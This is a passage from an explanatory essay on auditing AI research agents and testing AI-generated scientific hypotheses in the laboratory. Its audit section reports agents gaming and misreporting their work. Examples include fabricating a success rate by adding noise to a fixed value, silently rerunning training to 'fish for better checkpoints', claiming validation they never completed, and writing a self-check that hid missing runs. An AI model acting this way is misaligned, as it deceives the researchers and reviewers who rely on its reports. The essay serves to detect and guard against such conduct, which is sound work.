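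It is hard to know which conditions have to stay the same. An agent that thinks the relative window measures the sharpness of the burst has no reason to worry about the number of photons, even though that number is what makes the method fail. Eulig therefore recommends at least one test under changed conditions before anyone accepts a new scientific claim. The fixed window of 1 nanosecond also needs further tests, because all the simulations used particles with an energy of 40 billion electronvolts. A muon with ten times that energy may produce more showers along its track, which could change the right window.

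## Checking that the reported work was done

The checks so far assume that somebody ran the simulation. Suppose an agent writes, "I ran the hundred-bead program ten times and got an average period of 0.660 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.002." A language model can write this sentence whether or not it ran anything. Here the nonzero standard deviation is a clue, because the program uses no random numbers and ten runs with the same inputs should agree exactly. Usually there is no such clue, and a reader has to compare the report with the agent's trace, code and output files.

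Although the model doesn't write the command outputs in its trace, it does write the code, and a program can save "0.660" to a results file without simulating a spring. An output file is good evidence only if somebody has also looked at the code that produced it.

An agent could mislead a reader about the spring in several ways. It could make up the number. It could run the program with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 beads and report only the run that agreed with the claim, which is selective reporting. It could fit the spring's stiffness to a measured period and then claim to have predicted that same measurement. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the work being tested. Or it could fail to get the bead program working, calculate the period from a formula and call the result a simulation.

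### How often papers and records disagree

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists also specified what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15 resulting problems, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and submitted a paper with its code and logs. The agents had no time limit and were told that every number in the paper must match an entry in the logs.

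None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the part of the assessment that covers integrity. Many had more than one problem:

| Problem | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The code does something other than what the paper describes | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
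| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of an existing method | 15 |
| Typed-in results appear as computed ones | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

A paper failed if it missed a single criterion. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21, but still none from the other six agents. The judge, the language model GPT-6 Astra, graded some of its own papers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again. It passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, but when the agents were grouped by developer, it ranked the groups in the same order. The exact figure of 114 therefore depends on the judge, but the finding that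 most of these agents write inaccurate reports is more reliable.

### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run, so most were not invented. For example, an agent might report a standard deviation where the text promises an average. Even a number that appears in none of the files may be real, because the agent could have calculated it without saving it.

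AI agents sometimes invent results. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a paper submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author. The paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of episodes in which the system reached its goal. But the program added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of counting successes. The noise made the results look like measurements.

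FabScore is an automated audit in which a coding agent lists the numerical results and figures in a paper, reads the code and logs behind each one, and runs the code if it still can't tell whether the result is right. Chen and colleagues applied it to 6,978 results from 144 AI-written papers. It confirmed 50.0% of them, classified 21.2% as fabrications and could not settle the other 28.8%. Human experts reviewed 144 of the alleged fabrications and agreed with 142, but nobody has measured how many fabrications FabScore misses.

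FabScore counts any mismatch between the paper and the code as fabrication. About a quarter of the mismatches in experimental procedure were formulas that the agent programmed incorrectly, which are mistakes rather than inventions. Simulated or typed-in values and made-up datasets account for roughly 40% of all flagged results. If fabrication means only numbers that no real run or measurement produced, the rate is therefore closer to 8% than to 21%.

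The rate also varied between systems. FabScore flagged more than half of the results from MLR-Agent, an older system, but only 0.4% of those from FARS, the newest system in the study. FARS's errors could still be large. In one paper, it reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but its own results file showed 2.2.

### Reporting the best of many runs

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way to train a language model. They compared the results with a recent method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the recent method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved none.

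When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation in the scores. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In their write-ups, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention them.

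Reporting only the best of several runs can produce a sizeable false improvement. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Someone who traced the reported score to its output file would find a real run with exactly that score, but the report is still misleading because it omits the other nine runs.

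In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found a similar bias in two older research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system tries several versions of a project and picks one to develop or report. It should choose using the training and validation data and look at the test data only once, at the end. To check this, the researchers ranked sets of five candidates from best to worst and reversed only their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score.

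Although this change should have made no difference, The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Neither system had trained on the test data, but the data still influenced which result each system reported.

The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easy tests. Luo and colleagues offered it 20 datasets with meaningless names, in five levels of difficulty. It chose from the easiest level 18% of the time when it had no other information, but 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory instead usually took the first four datasets on the list.

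### A different experiment under the same name

Luo and colleagues also tested whether agents use test data in training. They created a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, then secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with the reversed labels, so it should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score suggests that the agent trained the program on the test data.

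The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or generated a new dataset, which would have no reversed labels, and the resulting papers did not always disclose this. The trap was designed to detect systems that looked at the test answers. The AI Scientist v2 had not done so, but the trap exposed its changes to the data.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers and found that 93% of the runs executed successfully but only 13 were free of shortcuts. In one run, the agent was reproducing a system that finds relevant documents and generates an answer from them. The answer generator would not compile, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up exact matches, which produced the expected scores without any training. In another run, the agent couldn't download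 the trained model that the experiment was supposed to start from, so it trained one from scratch, which made the comparison with the original paper meaningless.

In 16 of the 17 flawed runs, the agent stopped before finishing the experiments but claimed to have completed the validation. One agent, for instance, tested only one of three required configurations. Yu and colleagues attribute much of this to limits on memory and computing time. They also list as failures two runs with correct numbers but nonstandard labels, which can cause problems in software but are not scientific errors.

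Agents seem to drift towards an easier experiment when the planned one is difficult. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, list "implementation drift under execution pressure" among the recurring failures in their four attempts to automate a whole research project. Changing an experiment that doesn't work is normal in science, but if the paper still describes the old experiment, readers can't tell that it changed or judge the new one.

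### What reviewers can see

Reviewers usually receive the finished paper, which may not be enough to check the work. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four problems: unsuitable test datasets, leaked test data, misused measures and selection of the best test results. They prepared 200 projects for each problem, half of which had it.

| What the reviewer received | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
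|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| The paper, traces and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The reviewer did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. The traces and code helped it most in detecting leaked data, raising its accuracy from 45.5% to 80%. However, the researchers had planted some of the flaws, including many of the leaks, and told the reviewer which problem to look for, so an unprompted reviewer might miss more. Even with all the records, the reviewer wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so its warnings were only a reason to look further.

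Chen and colleagues compared FabScore's findings with the AI reviews of 54 papers submitted to Agents4Science. FabScore found 1,027 fabrications across 38 of the papers, and the AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of those fabrications. Most of the reviews that caught something pointed to a contradiction within the paper, and only about 4% pointed to a mismatch between the paper and the code. By FabScore's definition, 16 of the 27 accepted papers contained at least one fabrication, compared with 22 of the 27 rejected papers. The reviews were therefore of some use, but acceptance was poor evidence that the agent had done the reported work.

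### The audit, in order

An auditor can start by copying the code and the original data to an empty folder, leaving out everything the agent's programs produced, and rerunning the work there. This will expose any result that appears only when an old output file is present. Programs that use random numbers may give slightly different results each time, so the auditor needs either the original random seed (the number that starts the sequence) or a range of acceptable values.

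An auditor can often catch a typed-in result by changing an input. Rerunning the program unchanged won't catch it, because the program will print the same number again. If the auditor raises the load on the spring from 0.2 to 0.4 kilograms, the period should rise from 0.66 to about 0.91 seconds. If the program still prints 0.66, it isn't simulating the spring.

Some experiments take too long to repeat in full, which is one reason FabScore left so many results unsettled. In those cases, the auditor can check a few results chosen at random. If a fifth of a paper's results are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong result about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

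Next, the auditor traces each number in the paper to an output file. Searching the files for the number is not enough. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a simple search accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong place. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The closest match was a setting in a configuration file, and none of the 24 was the result the sentence described.

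Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching number in the results files. In one paper, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" gave the value 0.8749, and a results file had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". To check that the match isn't a coincidence, the program repeats the search with ten slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certifies the original number only if the words match well enough and none of the ten altered values matches equally well.

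Human readers agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest (57% in one sample and 72% in another) also had a proper source. The auditor therefore has to look up the uncertified numbers by hand rather than treat them as false. A language model given the same evidence found more of the valid sources, but it also accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers.

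The third task is to check the dataset size, number of training steps and other settings given in the text against the code and logs. The auditor should also compare the list of completed experiments with the original plan. In one run studied by Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The model then wrote a program that checked for missing experiments using the list from the launch script, so the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

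The researchers read 64 of the agents' traces and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them.

The auditor then counts the runs the paper leaves out. The trace should show how many times the agent trained a model or changed a setting, and which results it discarded. If the paper gives the best of ten runs, the auditor can replace it with the average of all ten. These checks need a complete record, which agents often fail to keep. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, such as a plan written before the tests, logs for each training run or a list of attempts.

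Finally, the auditor tests the method on data that the agent never saw. For the spring program, this could be several new combinations of load and stiffness. A method that scored well only because of leaked answers or lucky selection should do worse on the new data. The auditor shouldn't let the agent see the result and try again on the same data, because the data would no longer be new.

These steps catch different errors. The Agents4Science program with the fixed success rate would pass a rerun, and its reported number could match its output file. The auditor would have to read the code or change an input to catch it. The repeated training runs in the Epoch AI study would pass both of those tests, but the auditor would notice them when counting the runs. None of the steps would catch an agent that takes credit for an existing idea, so somebody who knows the field has to check for that.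 In the same study, GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a method based on the one it was supposed to rediscover. It probably knew that method from its training data, and its write-up did not mention the source.

### Keeping the record from the start

An audit is easier if the agent has to follow a fixed plan and keep records as it works. Yu and colleagues built a system, ABE-Ralph, that begins by writing a contract for each experiment, a file that lists the necessary parts of the method, the dataset, the comparisons and the measures of success. If the computer runs out of memory, an ordinary agent might shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, which discards 15 of every 16 pixels. Under the contract, the agent can process fewer images at a time but can't change their size.

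After the run, ABE-Ralph compares the results with those in the original paper, checks whether the experiment's logic matches the claim, and searches the code for the required parts. Its average score for reproduction quality was 44.2. Disabling the comparison of results lowered that score by only 0.7 points, while disabling the logic check lowered it by 5.5. This fits the example of the answer generator, where the agent got the right scores with the wrong method.

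However, the contracts don't prevent most failures. The 30 reproductions, of which only 13 were clean runs, came from tests of this system. The system scored higher overall than Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent given equivalent instructions (58.8 to 51.0), but Yu and colleagues designed both the system and the scoring.

A program can also copy each result from its output file into the paper, so that the model never types the number. Some of the agents in *Into the Unknown* already insert results this way. Vyas and Stoev used the same principle when they had their program, rather than the model, calculate the chirp mass from the masses in the goal. Inserting results automatically prevents copying errors, but the agent can still point the program to the wrong file.

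### Accurate reports of misleading experiments

A report can pass an audit and still reach a false conclusion. In some of the reproductions that Yu and colleagues studied, the code worked properly, but the agent had run the experiment on a much smaller scale than the original. In one of these, simpler networks did better than U-Net, a type of neural network for analysing images, which reversed the original finding. An agent could report this result accurately, including the size of the dataset, and still be wrong to conclude that the original paper was mistaken, because U-Net's advantage may appear only with more data or longer training.

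An agent can also report a failure honestly. On one problem in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed the data-efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on all three materials used to test whether it generalized. It then wrote its paper around those results. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, but a reader of the agent's paper would at least know that the method had not met its goals.

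The simulated pen from the beginning would pass the whole audit, because the text matches the code and there are no hidden runs. But the audit doesn't check whether a real hand works like a hinge.

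## Testing a claim in the laboratory

A person can do all the checks so far at a desk. They worked for the spring because Newton's laws are enough to predict how it moves. Nobody has equations like that for how a new drug affects a leukaemia cell, so to test a generated claim that the drug kills the cell, somebody has to put the drug on real cells and count how many survive.

### When only a measurement will do

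A simulator computes the consequences of the laws programmed into it. If a drug slows a cancer by acting on a protein that nobody has connected with that cancer, a simulation that omits the protein will show no effect at any resolution. Living systems also vary in ways that are hard to predict. For example, two leukaemia cell lines can respond quite differently to the same drug.

For materials, the hard part of simulation is usually solving the equations. Physicists know the laws that electrons obey, but solving them exactly for more than a few atoms takes too much computation, so they use approximations. Common versions of density functional theory, the method PhyVer used, put silicon's band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) at roughly half the measured 1.1 electronvolts. People who work with silicon know about this error and can correct for it. For a material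 that a model has just proposed, nobody knows how large the error is until somebody makes and measures it. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences lists simulated breakthroughs that did not match reality among the failures of AI in science. Even making the material may not settle the question. Chemists disputed the new materials reported by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory.

Each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, whereas checking a mathematical candidate can cost almost nothing, as Zitnik points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). Somebody therefore has to choose a handful of proposals to test, and that choice affects how we should interpret the success rate.

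*Genesis* (2024), a plan for automating research in systems biology, argues that hallucinations may even be useful here as new hypotheses to test by experiment. This seems right, as long as nobody relies on them before seeing the results.

### Timing the spring

The spring shows how to design such a test. The model's formula predicts a period of 0.674 seconds, and the correct one predicts 0.660. Nobody can reliably measure that 0.014-second difference by timing one bounce with a stopwatch, but a person can time 20 bounces together. The predictions are then 13.48 and 13.19 seconds, about 0.29 seconds apart.

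The tolerance from earlier, 0.005 seconds per bounce, becomes 0.1 seconds over 20 bounces, so the claim fails if the average is below 13.38 or above 13.58 seconds. Before starting, the person writes down this range, the number of runs, and the reasons for discarding a run, such as the load hitting the stand. Otherwise they could keep timing runs until the average happened to fall within the range.

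Repeated runs will give slightly different times because people press the button a little early or late. If the times have a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, a single run is nearly useless, since it would fall outside the claim's range about half the time even if the claim were true. Averaging n runs reduces the standard error to 0.15/√n. For ten runs this is 0.047 seconds, a sixth of the gap between the predictions. A true claim would then fail only about 3.5% of the time, and this false one would pass less than once in 10,000 tests.

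The uncertainty in the stiffness affects the experiment as it did the simulation, and more runs can't remove it because the error is the same in every run. If the stiffness is 19.2 N/m instead of 20, an error of 4%, the correct formula gives 13.46 seconds and the false claim would easily pass the test.

So the person has to measure the stiffness without using the period. One way is to hang a weight on the spring, add another 200 grams and measure how much further it stretches. A spring of 20 N/m stretches by another 9.8 centimetres and one of 19.2 N/m by 10.2. Measuring this to half a millimetre gives the stiffness to about 0.5%, and an error of that size changes the predicted time by only 0.03 seconds. Using the extra stretch matters because the total stretch also includes the effect of the spring's own weight.

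Another method doesn't need the stiffness at all. If c is the disputed fraction of the spring's mass, then:

T² = (4π²/k)(m + c·m_s)

The person times several loads and plots T² against m. The points should lie on a nearly straight line, which reaches zero at m = −c·m_s regardless of the spring's stiffness. For this spring, that is −30 grams if the model is right and −20 grams if the fraction is one third. However, the person has to extend the line beyond the lightest load to find this point, which magnifies small errors.

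The stopwatch and the counting also need a control, a case where the person already knows what should happen. For example, ten small swings of a pendulum 44 centimetres long should take 13.31 seconds. If they seem to take 13.6 seconds, something is wrong with the timing, and the spring results can't be trusted either. A common mistake is to say "one" when releasing the load, which gives 19 bounces instead of 20 and an error of 0.66 seconds, more than twice the gap.

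Finally, the person with the stopwatch should be blinded, meaning that they don't know the predictions. Someone who expects 13.48 seconds may decide that a run of 13.1 "felt wrong" and repeat it, but keep a run of 13.5 that felt just as bad. If ten blinded runs average 13.2 seconds and the measured stiffness is 20 N/m, the model's formula is wrong for this spring.

### Controls for living cells

Controls are especially important in biology because nobody can calculate what the treated cells would have done without the treatment. Researchers often dissolve a drug in a solvent such as DMSO, which can affect cells by itself, so they give the control cells the same amount of solvent without the drug.

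To test whether a drug harms one kind of cell in particular, researchers need to try it on cells it is supposed to spare, as well as run a solvent control. Bleach, for example, kills cancer cells in a dish, but it kills healthy cells too. A positive control, which is a treatment already known to work, is useful when the new drug seems to do nothing. If the positive control also does nothing, the cells or the instrument may be at fault.

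Researchers can easily overestimate the sample size. An instrument may measure 4,000 cells from one well of a plate, but those cells all received the same dose from the same pipette. If the pipette delivered too much, all 4,000 measurements are off in the same direction. The sample size is therefore closer to the number of wells, or even the number of days on which researchers repeated the experiment.

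As a rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two groups needs about 16(σ/Δ)² wells per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ, where σ is the standard deviation between wells. If σ is 20%, four wells per group are enough to detect a 40% change, but detecting a 10% change takes 64.

### Four sets of proposals

Researchers have taken proposals from language models into the laboratory in at least four well-known cases:

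| Source of the proposals | What it proposed | What researchers tested | Comparison | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pairs of drugs for breast cancer, in two rounds | 12 pairs, then 4 | Non-cancerous breast cells; positive controls | 3 of 12, then 3 of 4 |
| Google's Co-Scientist | A ranked list of drugs for leukaemia | 3 drugs | A cell line without leukaemia | 1 of 3 |
| Robin | 30 drugs for an eye disease, then a second list | 5 treatments, then 10 drugs | Cells that received only solvent | Y-27632 in the first round; ripasudil and KL001 in the second |
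| Claude agents | 19 reports on possible enzyme systems | 1 system, called ART | The virus's other RNA | Its DNA repeats produce RNA; its function is unknown |

The numbers in the last column don't measure the same thing, so the table can't rank the systems.

### Drug pairs for breast cancer

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would harm MCF7, a line of breast cancer cells, without harming MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. Each pair could include at most one cancer drug, and both drugs were supposed to be affordable and easy to obtain. GPT-4 proposed no cancer drugs.

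The researchers wanted synergy, meaning that two drugs do more together than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose one drug leaves 80% of the cells alive and the other leaves 70%. By one common definition, drugs that act independently should leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% alive together, so a pair that leaves only 40% is synergistic. A pair that leaves 90% when the separate effects predict 95% is also synergistic, but it would make a poor treatment because most of the cells survive.

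GPT-4 received the 12 results of the first round before it proposed the second. The apparent rise in the success rate, from 25% to 75%, is weak evidence that it learned from them, because the second round tested only four pairs and used an easier standard. The three successes in the first round scored above the positive controls, while those in the second only needed positive synergy scores.

Three passes out of 12 also don't show that GPT-4 chose well, because that depends on how many randomly chosen pairs would have passed the same test. If one in four would, GPT-4 did no better than chance, and if one in a hundred would, it did far better. A fair comparison would mix random pairs with GPT-4's, under coded labels, and test them all on the same plates.

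Researchers have used MCF7 as a model of breast cancer for more than 40 years, so GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about what harms these cells. That helps with generating ideas, but it makes the result a poor guide to how GPT-4 would do on a less studied disease. Tests on cells in a dish also can't show whether a patient could tolerate the dose.

### A leukaemia drug that worked unevenly

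Co-Scientist is a group of agents, based on Google's Gemini, that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, researchers asked it for drugs that nobody had tried against acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) and that had no earlier laboratory evidence for that use. It listed candidates without feedback from experts, who then reviewed the list and chose the top three: nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide.

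The one that worked, KIRA6, blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with badly folded proteins. It reduced survival in several AML cell lines. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that it was most active against the KG-1a line, while MOLM-13 and HL-60 were less sensitive. If the researchers had tested only KG-1a, they would have seen a strong effect without any sign that it might not apply to other patients.

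A treatment has to harm the acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) cells at a dose well below the one that harms the control line, TK6. Thakur adds that cell lines can't replace the later tests of whether a treatment is safe and effective in people.

Experts reviewed the list first, so the success rate of one in three measures the experts and Co-Scientist together, and we can infer little from it about the drugs further down the list. Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea as moderately new because other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML, though not with KIRA6. That rating seems fair.

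Co-Scientist also proposed drugs for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. In a separate 2025 study that Thakur describes, two of the three drugs it recommended reduced scarring in organoids, small clumps of human liver cells that reproduce some features of the organ. An organoid contains several kinds of cell, so it is a more realistic test than a single cell line, but it lacks a patient's blood supply and immune system.

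### Robin and two readings of the same data

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, connects AI agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye swallow and break down debris, a process called phagocytosis. A language model ranked Robin's 30 candidate treatments by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers tested the top five.

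The researchers treated cells with a drug, or with DMSO alone, for an hour. They then added *E. coli* beads, which glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Robin had recommended fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells instead of beads, because cells of the type tested have to clear that debris in a real eye. The researchers say they used the beads because those were available. The change matters because a drug that helps cells swallow bacterial material may not help them clear fragments of the retina.

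The first round's success, Y-27632, was largely expected, because Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that this drug improves phagocytosis in the same kind of cell. The researchers say the new idea was to treat dry macular degeneration by using drugs of this type, called ROCK inhibitors, to improve phagocytosis. The experiment was still a useful check that the assay could detect an effect.

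In the second round Robin proposed ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin's data agent calculated that ripasudil raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with DMSO, an increase of 650%. A human scientist who analysed the same data also found that the drug helped, but put the figure at 1.75-fold, an increase of 75%.

Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two analyses as similar, except that the human one also removed background light, which turned out to be minimal. Removing it therefore seems unlikely to explain a fourfold disagreement on its own. The disagreement may also come from how points on a plot were selected as single, living cells, since scientists select them differently and the agent's own results can vary between runs. A careful experimenter would set the selection rule before seeing which wells contained the drug and apply it to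 every well. Until someone explains the disagreement, the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

The comparison between the two ROCK inhibitors is even weaker. Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 in the agent's analysis, but the cells received ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20 micromolar. The paper acknowledges that a proper comparison would need several doses and longer treatment.

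Robin also suggested measuring which genes Y-27632 affects. The drug roughly tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells. Thakur reports that ABCA1 activity also rose in cells treated with ripasudil, and calls the original finding a clue to how the treatment works, not proof. To test the mechanism, researchers could disable ABCA1 and add the drug again. If the cells still swallowed more beads, the rise in ABCA1 would not be the cause, at least in this assay.

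The paper's abstract says the researchers identified "a novel treatment" for the disease. They tested cells in plates, so "candidate" would be more accurate.

### Repeats beside a viral gene

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to notice the long array of DNA repeats beside its gene, together with a partner protein, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Anthropic named the system ART. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

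*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists gave Claude one brief, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The Claude agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, scoring 3,564 candidate families and writing 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading the sequence next to an odd enzyme's gene when it noticed repeats that it said were visible "by eye". Before reporting them, it counted them, checked whether known systems had anything similar and looked for earlier papers.

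Anyone can confirm that the repeats exist by looking at the same DNA, but finding out what they do is much harder. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the array into distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which makes it less likely that the array is inactive leftover DNA. But Constantin notes that the team still had to show that the enzyme does anything at all, and that it acts on these RNAs.

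To investigate the second question, researchers might look for short DNA copies of the RNAs in infected bacteria. The phage's own genome contains the repeats, so finding DNA with the right sequence wouldn't be enough to show that the enzyme had copied the RNAs. The researchers would also need a control phage with a mutation that disables the enzyme. If both phages produced the same DNA, that would count against the idea that the enzyme copies these RNAs.

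Outside scientists were interested but cautious. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, called the connection "genuinely intriguing". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Other biologists thought the announcement was overblown. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

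Who found it first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively and kept drafts on a private account. According to Recul, he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

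Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of how the agent found the pattern, but they can't rule out that somebody else had seen it earlier or show exactly what the model had learned in training. Neither uncertainty affects whether the repeats exist or what the enzyme does.

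### Adding up several experiments

In all four cases the evidence came from several tests, some stronger than others. Running experiments until one of them looks convincing produces false alarms. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that lets an agent keep running experiments while controlling the error rate.

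POPPER tests a claim against its null hypothesis, which is that the claimed effect doesn't exist. One agent designs an experiment, another carries it out, and POPPER converts the result into an e-value. An e-value is like the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis, so an e-value of 3 means the £1 became £3. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most £1.

If the agent stakes everything it has won on the next experiment, the payouts multiply. Three experiments with e-values of 3, 4 and 2 turn £1 into 3 × 4 × 2 = £24. If the null hypothesis is true, the average final payout is still at most £1. A payout of £20 or more can therefore happen at most 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above £1. In general, the threshold for an error rate α is 1/α. The £24 payout passes the threshold of £20 for a 5% error rate, but the £12 from the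 first two experiments does not.

POPPER calculates e-values from p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that has to be fixed in advance. With κ = ½ it becomes:

e = 1/(2√p)

A p-value of 0.05, the usual standard for a significant result, gives an e-value of 2.24. It takes four such results to pass 20, since 2.24⁴ is about 25. The e-value of 2 in the example corresponds to a p-value of 0.0625, which would not count as significant in many journals but still adds evidence. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and reduces the total, so a disappointing experiment counts against the claim instead of being dropped.

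In the paper's example, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first experiment has a p-value of 1, so the total falls to 0.5. The second, with a p-value of 0.0088, raises it to 2.67. The third produces no p-value, and the fourth, with 0.00047, brings the total to 30.78. Multiplying the results from the three experiments with p-values gives about 61.5, twice the printed total, though both totals pass the threshold. It would explain the difference if POPPER entered the failed third experiment as a p-value of 1, which is a cautious choice.

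### When the e-values really multiply

Huang and colleagues require each e-value to average at most 1 under its null hypothesis, given all the data the agents have already used. This condition is weaker than independence, although people often describe the experiments as independent. Independent experiments meet it, but so can an experiment that the agent designed in response to earlier results, if it uses new data.

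Analysing the same data again breaks the condition. Suppose a bet on an experiment pays 4 times the stake with a probability of one quarter and nothing otherwise, which is fair if the null hypothesis is true. An agent that analyses its data three times and multiplies the payouts gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 in a quarter of cases, so its error rate is 25% instead of 5%.

The decision to stop may depend only on the data so far, which is easy to arrange. The null hypothesis of every experiment must also be true whenever the main null hypothesis is true, and this is harder to ensure. The second ZAP70 experiment looked for a correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and interleukin-2 genes across tissues. But two genes can both be active in immune tissue without either regulating the other, so the experiment could correctly find a correlation even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. POPPER would then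 count the correlation as evidence of regulation.

POPPER uses a language model to reject experiments that don't follow from the claim. At a target error rate of 10%, it wrongly confirmed 8.2% of false claims about interleukin-2, compared with 34% without this filter. On two other sets of claims, its error rates were 8.5% and 10.3%. It confirmed between 58% and 64% of the true claims.

However, the researchers created the false claims by shuffling columns of data, which destroys every relationship in them. A shuffled dataset can't contain two genes that rise and fall together for a reason other than regulation. The measured error rates therefore show that POPPER rarely finds patterns in noise, but not that it can tell correlation from regulation. When people rated 90 of its proposed experiments, they accepted 77% as following from the claim, while the filter accepted 85%.

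The guarantee also depends on the model doing the statistics correctly. With the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER wrongly confirmed 78% of the false claims about interleukin-2. In an analysis of POPPER's failures, misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause, at 35.9%, while hallucination accounted for only 0.8%. These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

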